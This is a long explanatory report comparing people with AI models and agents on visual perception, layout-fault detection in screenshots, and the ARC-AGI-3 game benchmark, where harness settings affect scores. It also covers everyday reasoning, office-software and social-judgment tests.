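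People kept a lead of about five points on questions that require combining several views of a three-dimensional scene. They were 21 points ahead at picking out a described object in such a scene, and 22 points ahead on a mixed category called visual recognition. Rasheed and colleagues took human scores from the original tests, where those existed, and did not test anyone themselves, so a human score may cover only some of the questions behind the model's score. This makes a difference of a fifth of a point meaningless and even the larger differences approximate.

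Models score well on average at reading ordinary documents because these mostly contain the words a reader would expect. On HumanSightBench, however, the best score for recognising the content of a text was 45.3%, and the misspelled speech bubble suggests one reason. When a sign or label has a typing error, a model may report the correct spelling, which matters for proofreading because a person who reads what is there will catch the error. Su and colleagues give such cases as illustrations and did not measure how common they are.

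Models that score well on single questions can still fail when they have to get everything in a picture right. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had 25 models describe 1,038 detailed images and checked the descriptions against more than 10,000 statements. Each image had about four essential facts, and a description that got any of them wrong scored zero. The best model averaged 70%. Models often passed individual checks but failed when they had to pass several at once, and almost all of them did worst on pictures of web pages, apps and other screens. The test has no human baseline, so it doesn't show that people would do better, and few people would have the patience to describe every detail of a busy screen.

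A model's score on a prepared picture also doesn't show how well it will do when it must find the picture first. *Seeking in Space* (November 2026), a test of spatial questions about three-dimensional scenes, compares models that receive the relevant views with models that must move around and collect them. The best models matched the human reference when given the right views but fell short of it when they had to collect the views themselves. Claude Opus also overtook GPT-6.1 Sol when the models had to collect views. The people in the study answered from supplied views, so it doesn't show how well they would have explored. But the results suggest that for the newest models, choosing where to look has become a bigger obstacle than interpreting what they see.

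### Human and model scores by type of judgment

The table shows the best available model or agent score beside the human score. Only ActiveVision compared people with agents that could write their own programs. HumanSightBench allowed models three tries per question, and its rows list the condition for including a question instead of a human score. The gaps between human and model scores are not directly comparable across rows because the rows come from different tests.

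| Judgment | People | Best model or agent | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing long routes through crossings | 100% | 40% (Claude Fable 5 agent) | July 2026, Zhang and colleagues |
| Tracing lines, newer model | Three reviewers agreed | 84.0% in three tries (GPT-6 Astra) | November 2026, Su and colleagues |
| Matching shapes and spotting differences | 94.3% | 66% (best agent) | July 2026, Zhang and colleagues |
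| Telling fine details apart | 96.5% | 86.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues |
| Counting, broad set of tests | 94.0% | 82.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues |
| Counting, after removal of questions models handled well | Three reviewers agreed | 27.5% in three tries (GPT-6 Astra) | November 2026, Su and colleagues |
| Children's visual puzzles | 94.1% | 68.5% (Kimi K2.6) | 2026, Chen and colleagues for people, LLM Stats for the model |
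| Picking out a described object in a 3D scene | 95.0% | 73.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues |
| Combining several views of a 3D scene | 94.1% | 89.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues |
| Spatial relations in a flat image | 95.8% | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues |
| Reading text in images | 98.0% | 98.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues |
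| Understanding documents and charts | 89.3% | 92.8% (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026, Rasheed and colleagues |

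## Which faults in a displayed page do people notice and agents miss?

Every image in those visual tests comes with a question, so the person or model knows what to look for. Someone who opens a finished web page has no such question, and often no picture of how the page should look, so they have to notice for themselves that a button is covering a price. An agent can also read the page's code, but many faults are hard to recognise there.

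### Three kinds of layout fault

*ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults on phone screens into three categories. The same categories apply to web pages.

| Family | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in any design | The page is broken, whatever style the designer chose | A label runs off the screen; two cards overlap; an image is missing; two options are selected where only one is allowed |
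| Inconsistent with the rest of the page | One element differs from the others of its kind | One button has sharp corners and the others are round; one icon or switch comes from another company's design |
| Bad text layout | The letters, lines or line breaks are badly set | Letters touch; a word breaks in the middle; one word sits alone on the last line; a label ends in dots although it has room |

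A person needs only a general idea of how pages work to recognise most faults in the first family. Faults in the second family take more patience to find, because the checker has to compare each button or card with its neighbours, but everything needed for the comparison is on the page. Faults in text layout range from obvious to barely visible.

Some faults don't show on a single screen. An app may call the same thing by different names on two successive screens, and a page may be consistent but break the company's brand rules. A button that does nothing looks normal until someone clicks it.

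### Why a faulty page passes its tests

A functional test is a program that performs an action and checks the outcome. For example, it might click "Add to basket" and check that the basket now holds one item. It usually finds the button by its name in the page's code, so the test can pass even if the button is the wrong colour or its label is cut off.

The code won't produce an error message either. A page's appearance depends largely on its CSS, the style rules that set sizes, colours and positions. A corner radius of 9 pixels is just as valid as one of 28, and CSS doesn't require all the buttons on a page to match.

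Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Coding with Eyes* when they built a test in which models recreate 984 desktop programs from screenshots. Linux has an interface that lists a running program's parts for screen readers and similar tools, and they used it to check whether a button existed and whether a click worked. The interface doesn't report colours, so they had to compare pixels on the screen. They had no rule for detecting overlapping, misaligned or badly proportioned parts, so they trained a separate image model on about 25,000 pairs of screens. Its similarity scores, which range from 0 to 1, are off by 0.09 on average, so it can't give a clear pass or fail.

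A program can easily detect that two boxes overlap, but it can't easily tell whether the overlap is a fault. *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers often place a floating button over a list, or a small counter over an icon. A rule against overlap would flag both as faults.

The same study found many more layout faults in narrower windows. The researchers explored 50 Android apps, first on a full screen and then on split and folding screens, and counted the faults by hand. Cases of cut-off text rose from 1,242 to 3,528, overlapping text from 644 to 1,526, and hidden controls from 414 to 1,224. Missing images rose only slightly, which suggests that the narrower windows caused these increases, not a larger number of screens. A page that a person or an agent approves on a laptop may therefore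 have many faults on a phone.

### What reviewers found on 26 rebuilt websites

The WebHarbor pilot is still the clearest case of agents leaving visible faults in finished work. Of the 26 sites, 13 had visual defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, so at most 12 were free of both.

*WebHarbor* lists 57 participants from 26 institutions, mostly universities but also Microsoft and Meta, so the 29 who reviewed sites were not ordinary users. Each reviewer compared a site with the original and carried out every task on it, such as booking a cabin, from start to finish. The reviewer then wrote up the defects as requests for a coding agent to fix, and rechecked the affected parts until they were satisfactory.

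The reviewers spent two to six hours on each site, and the sites averaged 37 pages, so they spent roughly three to ten minutes per page, including the time for the tasks. That is a careful inspection. Still, seeing that a picture doesn't match its description takes no training, and an ordinary adult with the same time and access to the original site would presumably find many of the same faults.

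The published prompts tell the coding agent to open the site in a real browser, check that the images load and match the items they illustrate, and try both narrow and wide windows. If the agents in the pilot had similar prompts, they left these faults in place despite being told to check for them.

### How well models find faults in a screenshot

An agent might find more faults in a site if it didn't also have to build it. Sun and colleagues tested this with faults they had made on purpose. Their program took a clean page, changed one thing in its code, such as the corner radius of one button, and recorded where the changed element appeared on the screen.

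The main test has 2,765 phone screenshots. Of these, 607 are clean, 920 contain a fault that would be wrong in any design, and 1,238 contain an element that doesn't match the rest of the page. A separate test of text layout has 367 faults, 75 clean pages, and 71 pages where every similar element has the same unusual spacing, so nothing is out of place.

The model sees only the screenshot and has to draw a box around each fault. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Recall is the share of real faults the model finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. F1 combines them into one number between 0 and 1:

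F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the results for five commercial models and for ProofJudge, a small model that Sun and colleagues trained for the task.

| Model | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | Recall, wrong in any design | Recall, inconsistent element | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 0.37 |
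| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 0.22 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 0.48 |

All five commercial models missed more than half of the faults in both families and raised many false alarms. The false alarms matter even more in practice, because most pages are fine. Sun and colleagues had two models check 64 generated pages for faults of the first family, and the models reported them on 11% to 14% of the pages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated pages have one such fault. Gemini 4 Argon would find 38 of the faults and also flag 162 of the 900 clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 would find 49 and flag 738 clean pages, so a person following up its reports would still have to check 787 of the 1,000 pages.

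The strict rule for boxes explains only a little of this. When Sun and colleagues relaxed it, Gemini 4 Argon's F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.43. More reasoning made no clear difference on a sample of 138 pages. One of the researchers checked 481 items by hand and found 85 labeling errors, such as a page labeled clean that had a fault of its own. Leaving those items out changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01. The five models don't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

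### Which of these faults would a person see?

People wouldn't necessarily notice a fault that a model misses, and icons are the best example. The five commercial models found only 5% to 19% of the icons taken from another design. Sun and colleagues examined 62 of these icons more closely and classed 43 as normal-looking on their page. Only someone who knew the brand's icon set could tell that they were foreign. The models found almost none of the 43, and an untrained person would have no better chance.

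The other 19 icons visibly clashed with the page, for example because their lines were thicker. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 32% of them. A person might well do better, but three AI models, not people, judged which icons were visibly wrong. Their majority verdict matched a human annotator's on 51 of the 62.

Of the 920 faults in the first family, 620 should be obvious to anyone. These are broken or cropped images, empty values, needless dots, overlaps, double selections and text that overflows its space. The other 300 are less obvious and include faint text, a changed typeface, buttons slightly too small to tap, and sections in the wrong order, which a person who has never seen the right order may not notice.

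Gemini 4 Argon missed about 570 of the 920 faults. Even if those included all 300 of the less obvious ones, it missed at least about 270 of the 620 plain ones. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 missed at least 169 plain faults. These counts may include faults that a model noticed but marked with a badly drawn box, since it gets no credit for those. They are still the best available sign that models overlook faults an ordinary person would see.

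Models find some text layout faults much more often than others. The three models tested found 47% to 72% of the layout faults overall. They found 86% to 100% of the words broken in the middle and about four in five of the needless dots. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol found only about a quarter of the words left alone on a last line, and 17% and 27%, respectively, of the labels with touching letters. In the mildest of those labels, the letters are closer together than normal by 0.08 of the font size, or about 1.3 pixels in 16-pixel text. The two models found 3% and 9% of these, and many people would probably miss them too.

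Claude Opus 5.5 found the most text faults, but it flagged 80% of the clean pages and 96% of the pages with uniform spacing.

Models do much better when they only have to decide whether a screen is faulty. Sun and colleagues also tested models on OwlEye, an older collection of 600 real Android screenshots, half of which have conspicuous problems such as missing images or overlapping text. Gemini 4 Argon flagged 96% of the faulty screens and 28% of the normal ones. The three other commercial models flagged at least 99% of the faulty screens, but also more than half of the normal ones.

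So models rarely miss a conspicuous fault on a screen. In a collection like OwlEye, only about one in 20 of the screens that Gemini 4 Argon passed would be faulty. A person would add little by rechecking those, and more by sorting real faults from false alarms among the screens it flagged. This wouldn't work for subtler faults, because a pass from the model is much weaker evidence that a screen has none.

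### What a small trained model can and can't do

Sun and colleagues built ProofJudge mainly to reduce false alarms. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that flagged more than 80% of the clean pages and had an F1 of 0.04. They trained it on 17,285 examples, 42% of them clean pages, so that it would also learn when to report nothing. Some of the clean examples contain an element that looks different on purpose, such as a highlighted tab, and are paired with a version in which the same element has a real fault.

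ProofJudge also has a filter, which lets it report a fault only when it estimates less than about a 1.1% chance that the page is clean. Without the filter, it flags 25% of the clean real screens and 58% of the clean generated pages. With the filter, those rates fall to 2% and 9%, and F1 rises from 0.46 to 0.48. Checking 1,000 pages costs about $0.04 with ProofJudge, compared with $4.42 with Gemini 4 Argon.

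ProofJudge still missed 41% of the faults that would be wrong in any design, 75% of the inconsistent elements and 57% of the text layout faults. It found only 5% of the labels with touching letters and none of the paragraphs with unusually tall lines. A page it passes may therefore still have faults, especially small ones.

It also does worse on screens from another source, OwlEye, where it flagged 25% of the normal screens and missed 29% of the faulty ones. An earlier version flagged none of the faulty OwlEye screens, because its training data included thousands of real screenshots, all labelled clean, and it learned to treat any real screenshot as clean.

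Using two models together helps only partly. ProofJudge found 328 faults in the main test that Gemini 4 Argon had missed, and together they found 55% of all the faults. But the pair also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean real screens and 24% of the clean generated pages. Someone else would still have to find the other 45% of faults and dismiss the false alarms.

### Spotting what changed between two versions

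When an agent edits an existing page, the checker can compare the new version with the old one. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They changed one style property of one element on a web page, such as the weight of a font or the rounding of a corner, and kept the pair of screenshots only if nothing outside that element had changed. The test has 3,900 such pairs, spread evenly over 13 properties and three sizes of change, plus 500 pairs of identical screenshots.

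Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 13 models in May 2026, found 40.7% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.7 found 31.2% and GPT-5.4 found 30.5%. All three are older than the models in the ScreenProof table, so current models may do better.

For any given property, models find larger changes more easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 60.5% of the largest changes and 22.7% of the smallest. But size doesn't explain why some properties are harder than others. Across the 13 properties, the share of the page that changed had almost no correlation with the models' average success (−0.08). Changes to the wording affect few pixels, but the best model found 70.3% of them, perhaps because a model can read both versions. Changes to a colour gradient affect many more pixels, but no model found more than 26.7% of them. Half of the models found 4% or less of the changes in line height.

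False alarms were much rarer than in ScreenProof. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 reported a difference in 0.4% of the identical pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.6%. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that giving a model a picture of the correct page makes it much less likely to report faults that aren't there.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested no people on these pairs, so the human side of the comparison is missing. People are also poor at noticing small changes. They can miss even a large change if a blink or a brief interruption hides the moment it happens, which psychologists call change blindness. Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark argued in 1997 that people need to be attending to an object to see it change. The changes in DiffSpot come from a program partly because human annotators would have picked out the conspicuous changes and overlooked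 many subtle ones.

A reviewer who remembers last week's version of a page is therefore a weak safeguard against small unwanted edits. An agent with tools can instead run a simple program that compares two screenshots pixel by pixel. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used such a program to confirm that each change stayed inside its element. If the old version is available and the page should otherwise be unchanged, the program will find changes more reliably than either a person or a model, but someone still has to decide whether a change was intended.

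### Does it help to let agents see the page?

Many coding agents correct their work using only text, such as error messages. Liu and colleagues built VF-Coder, a system that also looks at what the program displays. One agent plans the work, a second operates the program through screenshots and reports faults, and a third repairs the code.

VF-Coder debugged websites that another system, Bolt.diy, had built for WebGen-Bench, a set of 101 website-building tasks with 647 test cases. Accuracy rose from 31.8% to 41.8%. The gain was largest for sites that mainly present content, where accuracy rose from 25.9% to 45.1%.

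Only part of this improvement comes from looking, because the sites also had an extra round of repairs. An experiment on the 984 desktop programs separates the two effects. Gemini 3 Flash completed 21.7% of the tasks without debugging and 24.8% with debugging from text alone. The figure rose to 27.6% when one agent could look at the running program, and to 28.3% when the repairing agent also received a screenshot of the fault. Looking accounts for about half of the total gain. The agents' programs still differed visibly from the originals.

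Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, found a different benefit when they compared three ways for Claude Opus 4.7 to find the bugs in 102 AI-written web applications. Recall is the average share of an application's known bugs that the agent reported, and precision is the average share of its reports that matched a known bug. If an application has no bugs, the agent earns full credit only by reporting nothing.

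| Way of working | Recall score | Precision score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code without opening the application | 35.9 | 10.6 |
| Mouse, keyboard and screenshots, like an ordinary user | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Scripts that control the browser, plus screenshots | 42.6 | 38.3 |

An agent that only read the code found about as many bugs as one that used the application like an ordinary user, but it also reported many problems that never appeared when the application ran. Opening the application mainly helped the agent discard those reports.

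Even the best method was poor at recognizing applications without bugs. The published percentages imply that 79 of the 102 applications had bugs and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly rejected 12 of the 23 that had none. Its verdicts were right 83% of the time, compared with 77% for a tester that rejected every application.

Code can be more useful than a screenshot for finding inconsistent elements. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and a screenshot for each of 85 pages, each with one element whose corner, colour or surface didn't match its neighbours. They asked it to fix whatever didn't fit, and it repaired 95% of the faults. With only screenshots, it had found 40% to 54% of such faults, depending on the property. In the code, the odd element has a different number from the others, which a model is good at spotting.

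The advantage may be smaller in ordinary work. The researchers inserted each fault as a separate style rule, which may stand out more than an inconsistency an agent creates by itself. The model also altered about 12% of 40 clean pages. When it received Gemini 4 Argon's list of suspected faults, with instructions to fix only the real ones and change nothing else, it repaired only 55%, so a wrong report from a checker can be worse than no report.

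An agent may also accept a bad result even when it has access to the picture, as the maze-solving agent did with a route drawn straight through a hedge.

### How much evidence is there about untrained people?

No published study appears to have compared how well untrained people and AI agents find layout faults on the same pages. The claim that ordinary people are better at this is based on indirect evidence and intuition.

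Several researchers assume that people notice display faults easily. Sun and colleagues write that designers see such faults at a glance, but they tested no designers and leave a study with them for future work. *Minuku*, a paper on display faults in mobile apps, starts from the premise that humans recognise these faults intuitively, but does not measure whether they do.

The people who do take part are usually specialists. *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on display faults in Chinese-language apps, and design experts marked the faults on all 4,759 pages. Sun and colleagues report that nine models had an average F1 of 22 out of 100 for text that overflows its space and 11 for text that differs between screens. These scores are very low, but they compare models with an answer key that experts prepared using written guidelines. They don't show how many of the faults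 a single expert, let alone a layperson, would find on a first look.

*MLLM as a UI Judge* (2025), the closest study of ordinary users, compares models' judgments of 30 interfaces with ratings from crowd workers. These ratings show which designs people like, not whether they notice faults such as a cut-off label.

A comparison with untrained people would be fairly easy to run, since the ScreenProof screenshots are public and the right answers are known. Participants would need to see clean pages as well as faulty ones. People who know they are looking for faults may also see ones that aren't there, and nobody has measured whether they would flag fewer than the 18% of clean pages that Gemini 4 Argon flagged.

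People also miss bugs, as the work by Hong and colleagues shows. Human testers first listed the bugs they found in the 102 applications. AI agents then found a substantial number that the testers had missed, and the researchers had to repeat the process until neither side reported anything new. The final list also leaves out some purely visual faults. When people couldn't agree whether something was a bug, such as an element a few pixels out of place, the researchers changed the code to remove it.

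## Do untrained people still lead when an agent must act or learn something new?

Besides looking at pages and pictures, agents have to click, drag and type, and they often have to work out how an unfamiliar program behaves. Until recently, ordinary people were far better at this in at least one setting, games with unexplained rules. The best models scored about 0.5% on a test of such games in March 2026, but one scored 99.9% in September.

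### Games with no stated rules

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games, each with several levels. It is run by a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, and belongs to a series devised by the researcher François Chollet. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nothing explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things.

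People see the grid as a picture, while models get it as text, so the test measures how well a model explores, learns and plans. A model that miscounts objects in a photograph could still do well on it.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the human scores came from 458 members of the public, who each played for 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco. They earned about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. Nobody told them the games had anything to do with AI.

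ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried. It published 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and only 145 of them (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The 110 private games, which provide the official scores, are harder for both people and models.

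The scoring rewards completing a level in fewer actions. If the median person among those who completed a level needed h actions, and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is (h / a)², with a cap slightly above 100%. For example, if the median person needed 10 actions, an agent that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. An agent scores zero on any level it fails, and later levels count for more.

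A low score can therefore come from slow play as well as failure, but the low scores in the spring came mostly from failure. ARC Prize stopped an agent once it had used five times as many actions as the median person, so an agent scored at least 4% on every level it completed. An agent with a total score of 0.5% must have failed levels carrying at least 87% of the test's weight.

*momom2's Shortform*, a set of forum posts, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the choice of measure guaranteed a striking result. One complaint is that the human baseline includes only people who completed the level, no matter how many others gave up. That is a good reason to distrust the 100% figure. But OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, still far above any model's score in the spring.

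### What the harness changed

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning.

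OpenAI thought ARC Prize's harness, rather than weak reasoning, was holding its model back. Its staff read through the games and described the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Before each move, the model wrote private reasoning about what the coloured shapes might mean and what to try next, and the harness deleted that reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh every time, which would make a person play badly too. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

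OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The higher score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

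When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses and reported both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's own reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

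It also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This figure must be for the adapter, because an agent that efficient would have scored higher than 62.7%.

With the standard harness, increasing Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. Much of the reasoning in the standard harness probably went to reworking what the model had already worked out.

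Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold rise in eight weeks.

### Which harness gives the fairer comparison with people?

A harness can also help too much. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. In July, Schema took Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to 99% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol to 95%, without changing the models. Part of this came from rerunning games that scored below 80 and counting the better result. But the models evidently had most of the ability already, at a time when the best official score was 7.8%.

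But the designers of such a harness may have built their own understanding of the games into it. Another custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on a second. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but not harnesses made for the test.

The adapter is fair by that rule. It also gives a better comparison with people, because human players remember why they made their last move and commercial agents also retain their earlier reasoning. The standard harness is more useful for comparing different companies' models.

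The latest results are from 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores for both harnesses:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That is well above the standard score, so the run presumably used an adapter.

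All of these scores are above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, although Gemini's lead with the standard harness is tiny. The private games are harder, so the average person would probably score below 48% on them, and the models' true lead is probably larger. Faisal also reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline.

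People are still cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. A tester cost about $130 for a session that could include several games, though many of those attempts would have failed.

### Abstract puzzles, trick questions and office software

ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, followed the same course more slowly. Its puzzles show a few examples of a pattern and ask the solver to apply it to a new grid, with no exploration needed. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% and the average person scored 60% (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, 2025). The best entry in the competition that ended that November scored 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, and in November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

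The human figures for ARC-AGI-2 need the same care as those for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle if two of them solved it within two attempts. But however one interprets the panel's results, a model that scores 95.8% is well ahead of the average person, who scores 60%.

SimpleBench is a closer match for everyday reasoning. It has more than 200 text-only multiple-choice questions on space and time, social situations and trick wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, though Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports that they answered only some of the questions.

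OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench. A copy of the benchmark's page from November 2025 shows Gemini 3 Pro leading with 76.4%. Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, up from a previous best of 79.6%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter at the time. By 21 November, the maintainers had crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's title and the sentence that put people ahead of every model. This implies that a newer model has passed the human score of 83.7%, though the crossed-out sentence gives no new top score.

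With a sample of only nine people, the exact point at which they were overtaken means little. We can say only that people led o1-preview by about 42 points and have no measurable lead now.

OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) tests whether an agent can use ordinary computer programs. It has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. People completed 72.4% of them and the best model 12.2%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. Because the human figure comes from the original version, a gap of less than three points is too small to count as a lead for the model. But the people were computer science students, who probably did better than typical adults would. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, and there is no sign of a human lead on this test either.

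### Sliders, splitters and drag-and-drop

Agents can have a high average score on office work and still struggle with particular controls. ComponentBench's *The UI interactions that still break computer-use agents* reports on a test of 97 types of control, such as menus, date pickers and tables, taken one at a time across 2,910 short tasks. Agents succeeded on fewer than 60% of the tasks that involve sliders, drag-and-drop or splitters (bars dragged to resize two neighbouring panes).

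The models did much better overall. GPT-5.4 completed 83.8% of all the tasks when it worked from the screen image alone, and 90.4% with Browser-Use, a toolkit that helps models operate web pages. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 85.4% from the image alone and 95.2% with Browser-Use. The input mattered most for GPT-5 mini, a small model, which fell from 87% to 49% when it had only the image.

The evidence on human performance is limited. An annotator did every task twice, once without practice and once with, and the project cleaned up the recordings to serve as a reference. The project used these recordings to verify the tasks, so they show that a person can do each one, but not how often ordinary adults would succeed on the first try. Nearly all adults could move a slider, but some would let go at 48 instead of 50, which a strict test would count as a failure.

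The recordings are better evidence about speed. Even the fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as the person. In a long overnight job, speed may matter less than the errors, which add up from step to step.

All of the models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier. Given how ARC-AGI-3 results changed between spring and September, current agents may no longer be this clumsy. The latest measurements still showed a gap, but a user can check in a few minutes whether a particular agent has the problem.

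### Judging whether two people are friends

The evidence that humans lead at reading other people is weak. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people. Half the pairs already knew each other, and the task was to say which pairs were strangers. Each pair was discussing a playful question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal whether they knew each other.

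Three groups of about 90 American adults took part. One group read transcripts, one listened to the audio and one watched the video with sound. Each person judged 32 pairs, and 26 models judged all 96. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of the people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
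| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so nobody could tell anything from the transcripts. In all three columns, the difference between the majority vote and the best model is small enough to be luck, and the best model scored higher than the average person. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' ability, because the best of 26 was probably lucky and only three did clearly better than guessing. Still, a single reviewer who watches a clip has no demonstrated advantage over the best model.

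Seeing the pair as well as hearing them raised the average person's score by almost five points and the majority vote's by eight, but the best model score stayed the same. Girard and colleagues conclude that current models make too little use of visible behaviour.

The best model for video leaned towards answering "strangers", so it recognised 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other. People's majority vote recognised 75% of the strangers and 70% of the pairs who knew each other. On these clips, a group of people would catch many of the friendships that the model missed, but would also mistake strangers for friends more often.

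### Physical scenes, household tasks and video games

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents a test of what people understand about a scene without being told. One picture shows a row of law books with enough room in the gaps for two more. When asked whether two more would fit on the shelf, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three attempts. Another picture shows horses pulling a plough with taut chains, and all three models said each time that the chains were slack.

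Such errors would matter in an agent that plans a delivery or directs a robot. But individual examples can't show how often models make them, and some of the questions may be hard for people too. For example, telling whether a chain is bearing weight takes a close look and perhaps some knowledge of ploughs.

People and AI agents are harder to compare on household chores. An untrained adult can load a dishwasher, but a robot may drop a plate because its hand gripped badly, even though the model directing it judged the situation correctly. The agents considered here work through a computer, so robot tests are a poor guide to what a person would notice in these agents' work.

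Recent results on commercial video games don't include human scores for comparison. OpenAI lists several games that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten, including Pokémon FireRed, which it played from screen images alone. The model also won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended. That game is a sequel, so the model may already have known much of what it needed. These wins show that the model can learn and finish a long game. Testing whether it learns faster than a newcomer would require giving both the same unfamiliar game and counting their moves, as ARC Prize did with its puzzles.

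### How long does a human lead last?

The table gives the state of each gap and the date of the latest evidence. "Closed" means people no longer have a measurable lead over the best agent or model. The human and AI scores in the same row don't always come from the same test items, as the sections on each test explain.

| Task | People | Earlier AI score | Latest AI score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
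| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 60% on average | 3%, April 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | Closed by June 2026 |
| Games with no stated rules (ARC-AGI-3) | About 48% on average, public games | 0.5%, March 2026 | 100% with adapter, 81.2% with standard harness, December 2026 | Closed by September 2026 |
| Everyday trick questions (SimpleBench) | 83.7% | 41.7%, 2024 | Above 83.7%, November 2026 | Closed |
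| Office and desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 72.4% | 12.2%, 2024 | 75.0%, March 2026 | Closed |
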